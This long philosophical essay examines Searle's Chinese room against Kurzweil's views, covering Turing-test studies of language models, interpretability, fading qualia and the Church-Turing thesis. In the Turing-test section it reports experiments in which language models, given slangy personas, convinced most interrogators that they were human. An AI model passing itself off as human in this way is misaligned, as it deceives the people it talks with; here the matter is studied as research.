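Kurzweil argued for a stronger conclusion in a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which the AI commentator Alan reposted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*. He said that Searle's room could work only if it were as complex as a brain, and that it must therefore understand as much as a brain does. This does not follow, because the weather is enormously complex and understands nothing. Kurzweil himself called computing power necessary but not sufficient, and relied on the brain's organisation for the rest. Organisation would then have to produce the understanding, and he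 and Searle disagree about whether a program's organisation can do that.

Imagining more people doing the computer's work doesn't reliably change minds either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several earlier thought experiments in which crowds act as a computer, and their inventors used them to argue against machine minds. In "The Game", a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, and the protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. In 1978 Block imagined the whole population of China telephoning one another in the pattern of a brain's firing neurons, and asked whether it was plausible that China as a whole would then be in pain. People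 who find that absurd will probably still find it absurd if the crowd fills ten thousand planets.

Searle answered that feasibility doesn't matter, because the example is about what handling symbols amounts to, in any quantity. He is entitled to an impossible example, just as physicists are entitled to reason about frictionless surfaces that nobody can make. But physicists do so where friction doesn't affect the point at issue, and Searle's critics think that size and speed may be decisive here, as with the Churchlands' magnet.

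### One word by hand

Kurzweil and Moravec were guessing at the size of a program that did not exist, but the labour can now be calculated for real programs such as large language models. A large language model produces text one word-piece at a time (a short word or part of a longer one). It does so by arithmetic on its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Each word-piece takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

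A fairly small model has 8 billion parameters, so it needs about 16 billion operations for each word-piece. A year has about 31.6 million seconds. A man who did one operation every second, without sleeping, would need about 500 years to produce one word-piece, and about 15,000 years for a reply of thirty. He would first have to process the question, which would take about as long per word-piece.

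With a model of 405 billion parameters, the man in the room would need nearly 26,000 years to produce each word-piece. People speak roughly three word-pieces a second, so one second of talk would take him about 77,000 years, which is close to Moravec's guess of 50,000. A conversation of a few hundred word-pieces would take him millions of years, as Kurzweil said. At 500 numbers to the page, the parameters would fill some 800 million pages.

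The man would also be multiplying and adding numbers instead of matching Chinese characters by shape, as he does in Searle's version. No single number would stand for a character or a word. This makes no difference to Searle's argument, because arithmetic is formal too. But it would be harder to claim that one can see at a glance what the whole system is doing.

### Language models in the Turing test

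Kurzweil expected a machine without understanding to be caught quickly. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have tested language models in the three-party form of the Turing test. Their *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported on five-minute conversations, and their *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) added an experiment with fifteen-minute conversations.

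Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen. In the five-minute experiments, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants took turns as interrogators and human witnesses. They played 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. All the language models were prompted to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human; guessing would give 50%.

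| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |

Across both groups, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73% of its five-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn that model by the time of the longer experiment, so GPT-5 replaced it. In that experiment, 205 participants played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation, and still did no better than chance at telling GPT-5 or Llama from a human.

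ELIZA is the only machine in the table that almost everybody agrees understands nothing. Interrogators usually identified it as the machine, as Kurzweil would have predicted, but they took it for the human in about one in six of the fifteen-minute games. In the shorter games, some chose it because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. So a machine with no understanding can sometimes pass as human through fifteen minutes of questioning if the interrogator is not very competent.

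The interrogators seldom tested understanding. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they noticed that a witness did not know something and concluded that it was the human. Kurzweil had expected ignorance to expose the machine. Bergen says of the test, in UC San Diego's press release *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness". The effect of the persona supports him, because it roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, and instructions to use slang are very unlikely to have doubled the model's understanding of English.

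The main critics of these results object to the time limit. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues argue in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025, revised August 2026) that Turing never set one. He mentioned five minutes only in a prediction about how well machines would do by the end of the century. They think a short game divided between two conversations gives the interrogator too little chance to probe. They also suspect that some personas lower the judges' expectations. They compare a prompt from an earlier two-party test, which told the model to be young, sassy and bad at maths, with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy. Diane Proudfoot, who co-wrote the paper, had reviewed Kurzweil's book severely in 1999.

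Temtsin and colleagues ran their own test, with no time limit, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Interrogators took about fourteen minutes on average and identified the machine in 36 of 37 games. For comparison, the experimenters also ran Turing's original party game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games. The experimenters follow a reading of Turing in which a machine passes if interrogators do no better against it than against the man, and by that standard their machine failed badly.

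That machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an old model by 2026, and it was prompted to answer in formal language. The similar GPT-4o also did badly in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests when it had no persona. The choice of model and prompt could therefore explain the difference even if game length had no effect. Temtsin and colleagues found that game length did not significantly affect interrogators' accuracy. However, Llama's score with online participants in the table falls from 65% to 56% in the longer games, which is weak evidence that length matters. Nobody has yet published a test of a current model with a good persona, no time limit and expert interrogators, which is what Kurzweil's "competent interlocutor" would require.

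### Whether the program must be as complex as a brain

Of these models from Jones and Bergen, only Llama has a published size. It has 405 billion parameters, about one for every 250 of the hundred trillion synapses in a brain. If Kurzweil meant that a program needs as many parts as a brain to hold a convincing conversation, he was wrong about conversations of fifteen minutes.

Parameters and synapses are only loosely comparable, and nobody knows how to convert a count of one into a count of the other. A parameter is a single number that stays fixed after training, while a synapse's strength changes with use and with the chemistry around it, so describing one synapse might take many numbers. But a brain also has to see, walk and control breathing, and a program that only talks could presumably do without much of that machinery.

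Fifteen minutes of small talk is also a much easier task than the one in Searle's story, where the room answers whatever anyone asks. Kurzweil may still be right that passing an unlimited interrogation would require something as complex as a brain, but he doesn't need this claim, and his case might be better without it. The objection to Blockhead was that it would be impossibly large. The smaller a program is relative to what it can talk about, the less it can rely on stored answers, and the more reason we have to look for something like understanding in how it works.

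### What goes on inside a language model

Researchers are "deeply divided" over whether language models understand what they read and write, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The sceptics' best-known arguments derive from the Chinese room. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines its symbols only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. He concluded that some symbols must connect with perception or action.

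Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised this question about language models in 2020. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and starts replying as one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing, but it can't give useful advice when the other islander faces a bear and asks for help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes.

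Their story supports Kurzweil's premise, because the octopus is found out. They differ from him in expecting that machines trained on text would be found out too. That expectation has not held up, since today's language models give sensible advice about bears. The models have read a great deal about bears and the octopus had read nothing about them, but defending the octopus test on those grounds means giving it up. That leaves Harnad's complaint that a model trained on text has encountered the word "bear" many thousands of times but has never encountered a bear.

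Bender and others called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, arguing that they string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that this argument works only if meaning consists in how words refer to things in the world and what speakers intend by them. On other theories, a state can have meaning because of the role it plays inside a system, so one would have to examine the system to tell whether its states have meaning.

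Beckmann and Queloz have made the fullest case for understanding on that basis. They draw on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things connect, and look for three kinds of it in language models:

- Conceptual understanding, when a model represents many different descriptions of a thing in one and the same way.
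- Understanding of the state of the world, when it links these representations into facts and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding, when it replaces a mass of memorised facts with a compact procedure that yields them all.

Their main example of a concept comes from a 2024 study by Templeton and others of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers found a pattern of activity, or "feature", that appeared whenever the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether it named the bridge, described it in another language or showed a picture of it. The pattern reached full strength only for that bridge, so it did not simply stand for bridges or landmarks. The researchers then forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model had previously answered that, as an AI, it had none, but it now answered, "I am the Golden Gate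 Bridge."

A common objection to evidence of this kind is that a researcher may be able to read information out of a model that the model never uses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* raises this objection and mentions research that found places and dates laid out in an orderly way inside Meta's Llama 2 models. The objection does not apply to the bridge feature, because changing the feature changed the model's output. Many other reported representations have not been tested this way.

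As evidence of principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz cite "grokking", in which a network that has long seemed only to memorise its examples suddenly starts getting new ones right, and usually becomes simpler inside at about the same time. Blockhead could never do this, because it can only answer questions already in its table. The best-known cases, though, are small networks learning arithmetic, which is very different from open conversation. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that language models still use memorised passages and shallow word statistics alongside these better mechanisms, so the same fluent answer could come from either.

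So even the case in favour no longer rests on Kurzweil's premise. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point from the sceptical side. It notes that understanding has no agreed definition, and cites an account by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer on which understanding is causal knowledge about concepts, held in internal models of the world and the self. On that account, a language model without good enough internal models would fail to understand, however well it talked.

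Searle would not have accepted the Golden Gate Bridge result as evidence of understanding. If the man in his room ran Claude by hand, he could follow rules for replacing some numbers with larger ones and, many thousands of years later, produce a Chinese sentence meaning "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" without knowing that it mentioned a bridge. Searle would say that the feature is one more formal pattern, and that only the researchers know its connection to San Francisco.

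One answer to this does not depend on what the man or the researchers know. Beckmann and Queloz take it from Mollo and Millière, who argued in 2025 that training gives a model's internal states a function, because it keeps the states that help the model predict correctly. If a state's function is to represent the bridge, the model makes an error when that state becomes active for something else, whether or not anybody notices. Some philosophers explain in much the same way how an animal's brain states come to be about things, with evolution or learning in place of training. Anyone who accepts that explanation for animals needs a reason to reject it for models, and Searle's remark that symbols have no content, "conscious or unconscious", does not provide one. He would have a stronger case for saying that nothing in the model consciously grasps what a bridge is, since a state could have this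 function without any experience.

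## Simulation, duplication and functionally equivalent re-creation

Searle's main charge about consciousness was that Kurzweil confused simulating a process with duplicating it. A simulation models a process, while a duplication produces the process itself, possibly by different means. In The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that anyone thinking of having their mind downloaded ought to wonder whether the resulting hardware would be conscious. A simulation of their brain might say everything they would say and experience nothing. Kurzweil answered in his letter that he was proposing a third category, "functionally equivalent re-creation", meaning a non-biological system that does what the brain, or part of it, does.

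### The stomach, the heart and the calculator

Searle compared consciousness with digestion. A computer could model everything that happens in a stomach, but nobody would expect it to digest a pizza stuffed into the case. The model represents acid and enzymes with symbols, which don't dissolve food. He thought expecting consciousness from a computer that models a brain was the same mistake. He also wouldn't accept a computer's claim to be conscious as evidence, since he could already program his own machine to print "I am conscious".

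Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest the pizza. It could, but only because it would contain acid and enzymes, or something else that breaks down food. A computer might control the valves, but it would not digest the food. In Searle's terms, the artificial stomach is a duplication. The artificial heart, which Searle offered as a model for building a conscious machine, is also a duplication because it actually pumps blood, though it has no muscle. Kurzweil's example therefore gives no reason to recognise a third category besides simulation and duplication.

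Searle also objected that "functionally equivalent" is ambiguous, since it could mean equivalent to a person in outward behaviour or in causing conscious states. His pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to him, or better, at producing answers to arithmetic problems, but it does not have the conscious thoughts he has while solving them. He concluded that Kurzweil's phrase only "disguises" the distinction between simulation and duplication "for one step".

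Searle was right that "functionally equivalent re-creation" is ambiguous. The ambiguity doesn't matter for hearts, because everyone agrees that a replacement heart has to pump blood. But a brain both controls behaviour and produces experience, and a machine might conceivably do one without the other. Until somebody specifies which functions must be re-created, a person considering Kurzweil's downloading cannot tell whether it is meant to reproduce their experience or only their behaviour.

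But Kurzweil had partly indicated whether he meant simulation or duplication. In his letter, he refers to "functionally equivalent re-creations of [the brain's] causal powers". A machine that re-created all the brain's causal powers would have the power to cause consciousness, and Searle would agree that it was conscious. Searle doesn't address this phrase in his reply. Kurzweil doesn't explain how engineers would know that they had re-created this power as well as the ones that show up in behaviour.

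The calculator example is also a problem for Searle. A simulated stomach digests nothing, but a program that simulates a pocket calculator gives correct answers that are as useful as the original's. A good enough simulation of some processes does the same job as the real thing, because the job depends only on the pattern of steps and not on the material. Searle therefore needs a reason to think that consciousness is like digestion rather than arithmetic.

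Searle argues that brains cause consciousness by "specific neurobiological processes". That is true, but mechanical adding machines added by specific movements of gears, and addition turned out not to require gears. We can't tell from the brain's use of chemistry whether consciousness depends on the chemistry itself or on the pattern of activity it sustains. Searle could reply that a calculator only calculates because people interpret it that way, which raises the separate question of whether computation is in the physics at all.

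### Causal powers in other materials

Kurzweil complained in his letter that, according to Searle, "you can't be conscious if you don't squirt neurotransmitters", or carry out some other specific biological process. This misread Searle, who had allowed in his review that a machine with a different chemistry might be conscious, and who quoted that sentence back to Kurzweil. Searle required only that such a machine share the brain's causal power to produce consciousness, and he denied that shuffling symbols guarantees that power. Kurzweil's longer essay in the 2002 volume omits the phrase about neurotransmitters.

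Searle requires an artificial brain to have the brain's "causal powers", his term for whatever in the brain's workings produces consciousness, and he admits that we have very little idea what that is. The requirement therefore means only that an artificial brain must be able to do whatever it takes to be conscious, and Kurzweil could hardly disagree. Searle's substantive claim is that running a program cannot guarantee these powers, and he relies on the Chinese room to support it.

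Searle had also been much more pessimistic about silicon than his review suggests. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he called it "empirically absurd" to suppose that anyone could duplicate the causal powers of neurons entirely in silicon. This doesn't contradict what he wrote in 1999, since he presented it as a claim about the facts, not about what is conceivable, and silicon is only one alternative to neurons. But it is hard to see how he could be so confident about silicon if so little is known about how the brain produces consciousness. Kurzweil was less wrong about what Searle expected of silicon chips than about what Searle ruled out in principle.

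One commentator on Searle's 1980 paper thought that allowing minds made of other materials "gives the whole game away". The commentator argued that to recognise a silicon mind as a mind, Searle would need an abstract description of what it shared with a carbon one, and that this description could not mention the material. If so, what makes something a mind is more abstract than chemistry, which is roughly what believers in strong AI say.

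This argument is a little hasty. "Pumps blood" applies to hearts of both muscle and plastic, but it still describes a physical effect, and no program pumps blood merely by running. Searle can say that "causes consciousness" is abstract in the same way. But anybody can check whether a device pumps blood, while Searle has no comparable description of what a brain does to produce consciousness. He therefore can't yet say what an artificial brain would have to do.

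Searle and Kurzweil were closer on how to build a conscious machine than either acknowledged. Searle proposed finding out how the brain causes consciousness and then building something with an equally effective mechanism, and Kurzweil proposed reverse engineering the brain. But Kurzweil expected to find methods of processing information that could run on faster hardware, while Searle expected to find a physical mechanism that would have to be rebuilt.

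### Replacing the brain a piece at a time

Kurzweil's best evidence for functionally equivalent re-creation was that doctors already implant devices in people's heads. He mentioned replacements for parts of the brain in deafness and Parkinson's disease. The device for deafness, the cochlear implant, turns sound into electrical signals and sends them to the auditory nerve. It is a duplication by Searle's standard, because the nerve receives real signals and the patient really hears. But it mostly replaces the inner ear, and the patient's living brain does the rest. It shows that an artificial part can help produce a conscious experience, but leaves open whether one could do so by itself.

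Kurzweil extends the case in the following way.

1. An implant can take over the job of a small part of the nervous system, and the patient remains conscious.
2. Surgeons could go on to replace another part, and then another.
3. No single replacement would put an end to the patient's consciousness.
4. So a patient whose whole brain had been replaced would still be conscious.

Searle answered that Kurzweil was "now abandoning the main thesis of the book", which was that consciousness is entirely a matter of computation. Kurzweil had written that "we will be software, not hardware", but a patient whose brain consists of implants is still hardware, and each implant works through its physical effects on the surrounding tissue. If the patient stays conscious, that may be because the implants have the causal powers that Searle says consciousness requires.

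The charge is only partly fair. If a device of any material could replace brain tissue as long as it responded to its neighbours as the original tissue did, the material would seem not to matter, which is most of what Kurzweil meant by calling us software. But this doesn't show that a mind could be downloaded. The implants are separate physical parts that act on one another, as neurons do, whereas a downloaded mind could be a program on a single processor that computes the state of each part in turn. Kurzweil needs another argument to show that this difference doesn't matter.

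In the 2002 volume Kurzweil answered that he had argued both sides of the question. That may describe the book accurately, and setting out an argument for discussion does not mean abandoning anything. Elsewhere, however, he used gradual replacement as an argument of his own. Jaron Lanier had declined to put computers inside his "circle of empathy", and on Edge Kurzweil asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside it. He said computers could already emulate substantial clusters of neurons accurately, so "where on that slippery slope does Jaron find a stable footing?"

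Searle had worked through gradual replacement himself in 1992, in more detail than in the review. He imagined going blind as his brain deteriorated, and doctors plugging silicon chips into his visual cortex. The chips restore his sight, the deterioration continues, and the doctors carry on until they have replaced the whole brain. He described three possible outcomes:

- His mental life goes on exactly as before.
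- His consciousness shrinks to nothing while his behaviour stays the same. During an eye test he wants to cry out that he is blind, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."
- His mental life continues, but he gradually loses control of his body. The doctors conclude that he is brain dead and talk about unplugging him.

Searle thought that logic alone could not exclude any of these, although he considered it not even remotely possible in practice that his mental life would go on as before. He concluded that the brain's capacity to cause consciousness is distinct from its capacity to cause behaviour. Fully conscious paralysed patients show that consciousness can exist without behaviour, and the case of the shrinking mind is meant to show the reverse. Anyone who had the surgery Kurzweil envisages would have to worry about this second case, since neither their family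 nor their surgeon would notice anything wrong.

Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, pointed out that this case doesn't support Searle's claim that the chips left out conscious mental life. Searle tells the story from the patient's point of view, so it establishes only that the patient's own consciousness has gone. While the patient is fading away, a new consciousness might be taking over his body, with his name, memories and skills. The voice that reports a red object would then belong to this new person. Dennett is right about the logic, although the patient dies on either interpretation.

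### The fading qualia argument

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), David Chalmers tries to show that the shrinking mind is not a realistic possibility. He starts from what he calls a system's functional organisation, meaning how many components it has, what states each can be in, how each component's next state depends on the present states of all the components and on outside inputs, and how the system's outputs depend on those present states. It doesn't include what the components are made of. Chalmers claims that any two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, will have the same conscious experiences. For a brain, he thinks the level of individual neurons is probably fine enough.

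He supposes that he is wrong, and that a silicon copy of him with the same organisation would experience nothing. He calls the copy Robot and imagines a series of cases leading from himself to it. In the first case, a chip replaces one of his neurons. It has tiny converters that take in electrical and chemical signals and send out the ones the neuron would have sent. In the next case, a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. The series goes on until there are no neurons left. The organisation never changes, so the person behaves the same way at every stage.

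If Chalmers is conscious and Robot is not, consciousness must disappear somewhere along the series. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would remove a whole field of experience, and swapping that neuron back and forth would turn the experience on and off. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law of nature that contains such a jump. Otherwise, experience would have to fade gradually.

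Chalmers calls a person halfway along the series Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences a tepid pink. He complains about the noise but experiences only a distant rumble. He is alert and thinks clearly, yet he is mistaken about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational person could be so out of touch with his own experience. He concludes that the experience would not fade, and that Robot would be conscious too.

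Searle's patient, unlike Joe, knows what is happening to him. He is amazed and wants to cry out. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could account for this amazement. The remaining neurons are doing just what they would do in the healthy brain of someone enjoying the game, and Searle certainly doesn't want to say that the chips are amazed. Unless the patient's beliefs are independent of everything physical, he has no new ones. This is a good objection, and it leaves Searle with a case like Joe's, in which experience fades without the person noticing.

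Kurzweil's argument may rely on the same faulty reasoning as removing grains of sand from a heap one by one and claiming that the last grain is still a heap. Chalmers's similar-looking argument does not, because he allows that consciousness could come in degrees and objects to Joe for a separate reason.

That separate reason is the weak point. The principle that rational people can tell roughly what they are experiencing is based on people whose brains are made entirely of neurons. Somebody who doubts that silicon can support experience has no reason to assume it holds for a person who is half silicon. Chalmers considers patients who deny that they are blind, but sets them aside because their reasoning is damaged and Joe's is not. This deals with the patients, but nobody has ever examined a case like Joe's. Chalmers claims only that the alternative is implausible.

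He argues further against that alternative with a second thought experiment. A surgeon installs a silicon copy of one of his own brain circuits beside the original, with a switch to change between them. If silicon gave different experiences from neurons, flipping the switch could make a red apple look blue to him. His organisation would be the same either way, so he would notice nothing, even while paying full attention to the apple. Anyone who accepts this has to give up the idea that people notice large changes in their own experience, and could no longer be sure that such changes weren't already happening to everyone.

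The argument helps Kurzweil only with machines that copy the brain in detail, not with machines that behave like a person but work differently inside. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could hold even in a world where silicon minds are impossible because only neurons, glia (the brain's other main cells) and similar materials can have the organisation that consciousness requires.

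Where such copies are possible, however, the argument also applies to Searle's room. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people who each do one neuron's job. The people gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one man does all the work with marks on paper. Chalmers concludes that if the records preserve the brain's causal organisation, the system has experiences, though the man himself does not have them. Searle would surely deny that marks on paper could preserve anything that matters, but he would then have to say at which stage consciousness was lost, and how.

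### Neural networks as a way out

In the 2002 volume, Kurzweil also granted that a purely formal program would not understand anything, but argued that the machines he had in mind would use self-organising methods instead. He had already written in his letter that human thinking emerges from "millions of simultaneous self-organizing chaotic processes", and that "we can build machines the same way". The obvious example is a neural network, which consists of many simple units working in parallel. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, and nobody writes rules telling the network what to answer.

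Searle had briefly discussed neural networks in his review. He said that a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can, so the network adds no computational power, "and simulation is still not duplication".

Each unit in a trained network responds to its inputs by a rule that we can write down. A machine with a single processor can apply the rule to the first unit, store the result, go on to the next, and so produce the same output as the network. Training can be turned into steps in the same way, because it consists of small calculated changes to the connections. Language models, for example, are neural networks that engineers run as programs on digital chips, which is why it was possible to work out how long a man would need to run one by hand. Chaotic processes in the brain don't prevent simulation. Chaos makes a system hard to predict, but programs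 model chaotic weather every day.

Searle's answer therefore works against networks considered as programs, but it doesn't settle the matter for networks considered as physical devices. He holds that consciousness depends on causal powers, not computational power, so we can't infer anything about a network's causal powers from the fact that it has no extra computational power. A machine built from thousands of physical units that all act on one another at once has quite a different causal arrangement from a single processor working through a list. That arrangement might be part of what matters in a brain, and Searle can't rule this out, because he has allowed that artificial hardware could be conscious.

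Churchland and Churchland (1990) took roughly this position in *Could a Machine Think?*. They thought classical AI was unlikely to produce conscious machines but that systems that mimic the brain might. Dennett considered brain-like computing a form of strong AI. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he declared the old rule-based AI dead but called computational neuroscience "a brand of" strong AI.

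### What the Church-Turing thesis says

To support his claim about neural networks, Searle cited the Church-Turing thesis, which he had accused Kurzweil of misstating. The thesis concerns what logicians call an effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a method is effective if it meets four conditions:

- It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
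- It gives the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error.
- A human being could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil.
- It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

The Church-Turing thesis holds that if there is an effective method, such as long division, for working out a mathematical function, a Turing machine can compute that function. Alan Turing and the logician Alonzo Church arrived at the thesis separately in 1936 by very different routes, yet their definitions pick out exactly the same functions. All later attempts to define an effective method exactly have picked out those functions too, which is one of the main reasons for believing the thesis.

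The Church-Turing thesis explicitly covers only methods that require no insight or ingenuity. Kurzweil's version leaves out this essential condition and covers all problems that a human being can solve, including the many that people solve by insight and ingenuity. Insight may still be an algorithm running somewhere in the brain, but Kurzweil would have to argue for that separately.

Searle's version of the Church-Turing thesis, about problems with an algorithmic solution, is correct, but he was less careful in calling the thesis "a mathematical result". Turing thought that every argument for it ultimately rests on intuition, because the everyday notion of a mechanical method is too loose to prove theorems about. The philosopher Saul Kripke and several others have since argued that a proof is possible, but the usual view is still that the thesis is a very well supported hypothesis.

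Searle (2002) also overstated the Church-Turing thesis, arguing that a digital computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps, and that it "follows trivially" that the brain's operations can be simulated. This follows only if those operations can be described as steps that a person could carry out by rote, and the thesis leaves open whether they can. According to the encyclopedia, Dennett and the Churchlands' 1990 article make similar overstatements.

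The encyclopedia separates Turing's thesis from the much stronger claim that no machine of any kind can do what a Turing machine cannot. The stronger claim is false if it covers every imaginable machine. A machine that took half as long over each step as over the previous one could finish infinitely many steps in a finite time, and could then determine whether any given program would ever stop, which no Turing machine can do for every program. Whether the laws of physics allow a real device to outdo a Turing machine is a separate question, so *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (Piccinini, 2011) treats the mathematical and physical theses separately. Searle's remark about neural networks holds for every network that runs on a digital computer. Turing's thesis alone would not establish it for an idealised network whose connections could take any value with unlimited precision.

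Functionally equivalent re-creation could have given Kurzweil an answer to Searle if brains did something that no Turing machine can do. A machine that copied brains might then do it too, and a man following a program could not reproduce it. But Kurzweil holds that all brain processes are computable. He needs that claim, or something close to it, because otherwise a scan of a brain could not become software. If brain processes are computable, so are the self-organising methods that engineers copy from them, and the man in the Chinese room can follow a formal program that carries out those methods.

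Kurzweil then has trouble keeping his concession that purely formal programs do not understand. If he means it in Searle's sense, it also covers a program that runs a self-organising network, so the network can add understanding only through the physical device it runs on. This position is consistent, since digestion may be computable even though a simulation of it digests nothing. But it makes the hardware essential, so Kurzweil would have to give up his claim that "we will be software, not hardware". He could instead say that he meant only the hand-written rules of older AI programs, and that a program running a brain-like network would understand. This preserves his predictions about downloading minds, but the man in the room could follow that program too, so Kurzweil has to defend the systems reply again.

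## Intelligence and computation as observer-relative

Searle thought that Kurzweil confused simulation with duplication because of a deeper confusion. In his review in The New York Review of Books, he accused Kurzweil of failing to distinguish features that things have in themselves from features they have only because people treat them in a certain way. Mass is observer-independent, since a mountain would have it even if nobody had ever existed. Money is observer-relative, since a dollar bill would keep its chemical properties if everyone vanished but would no longer be money. Searle grouped molecules, tectonic plates and gravity with mass, and property, marriage, governments and football games with money. He claimed that Kurzweil shifted between observer-independent and observer-relative senses of his two most important notions, intelligence and computation.

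### Two senses of "intelligence"

Searle says he is more intelligent than his dog because he has mental processes the dog cannot have, and uses them to solve problems the dog cannot solve. This is true whatever anybody thinks about him or the dog. A pocket calculator has no mental life, so in this psychological sense it is no more a candidate for intelligence than a wristwatch or a car is.

People may call a calculator more intelligent than its owner at arithmetic. They mean that it outperforms them at a job they built it to do. Searle accepts this sense of the word, which he calls metaphorical and observer-relative, but he objects to treating "intelligence" as a scientific term with one precise meaning. He would have preferred the name "simulated cognition" to "artificial intelligence".

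The distinction does not show that machines lack intelligence in the psychological sense, since a machine with a mental life would have such intelligence. Searle assumes here that computers have no mental life, a view he bases on the Chinese room and his beliefs about brains.

### Computation in the eye of the beholder

Searle treats computation in the same way. A person who adds two and two is literally computing, but when a machine does the sum, only rapid changes in voltage occur in the machine itself. Engineers designed the circuit so that people could read those voltages as numbers, and according to Searle the addition exists only relative to that reading. He points out that when Turing invented the idea of the computer, the word "computer" still meant a person who computes, as "runner" means a person who runs.

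Kurzweil's book describes an experiment that used strands of DNA to plan a salesman's route through several cities that visited none of them twice. Searle objected that Kurzweil treated this as comparable to the brain implants that relieve Parkinson's disease. An implant changes what happens in the patient's brain, and would do so even if everybody forgot what it was for. The strands represent cities only because the experimenters decided they would.

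The contrast is real, but it leaves out the role of chemistry. The experimenters could choose which strand stood for which city, but chemistry then determined which strands joined up. With different chemistry, they would have got a wrong answer. So the computation depended partly on physics, and much of the later argument is about how far it did.

Searle had made his case more fully in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, published in 1990. He compared computers with carburettors. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which limits what it can be made of. A computer needs only parts whose states somebody can count as 0s and 1s, and which change in the right order. Writers on computation had said that one could be made of cats, mice and cheese, or of pigeons trained to peck. Searle thought this should have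 worried them. He argued that if anything people can describe in 0s and 1s is a digital computer, then so are the stomach and the state of Kansas, and we learn nothing about the brain by calling it one.

More fundamentally, Searle argues that syntax is not "intrinsic to physics". Nobody could discover 0s and 1s in an object the way they discover its mass, because people assign them. He compares this with finding a chair-shaped object in nature, which functions as a chair only for somebody who uses it as one.

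Commercial computers raise no difficulty, because their users assign a computational interpretation to what the machines do, but a brain has no user. Searle thinks that scientists who describe the visual system as computing an object's distance from the size of its image on the retina are tacitly imagining a little man in the head who reads the result. In his view, they might as well say that a nail computes how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood. He therefore argues that the claim that the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense, rather than that it is false.

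When Searle made the same argument in a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith objected that a computer can simulate digestion or an aeroplane landing, but nobody can use a digestive tract to simulate an aeroplane. Searle accepts that some physical systems are much easier to compute with than others. But some property of those systems must make them easier to use, and Maynard Smith could reasonably say that by "computer" he means a system with that property.

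### The step Searle called fatal

Searle wrote in his review that the distinction was "fatal to Kurzweil's entire argument", which he reconstructed roughly as follows.

1. The main thing that human beings do in their lives is compute.
2. Thanks to Moore's Law, people can build machines that compute better than human beings.
3. So machines will equal and surpass human beings in everything distinctively human.

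Searle answers that people do very little computing in the literal sense, because they rarely work through an algorithm to reach an answer. Describing some brain processes as computations can be useful, but in his view this is a fact about the description and does not support a claim about what human beings essentially do.

Kurzweil's letter to The New York Review of Books does not mention the distinction, as Searle noted in his reply. But Kurzweil in effect denies there that he ever believed people mainly compute. He writes that human thinking follows "a very different paradigm" from a chess machine's, and that its great advantage is its ability to recognise extremely subtle patterns.

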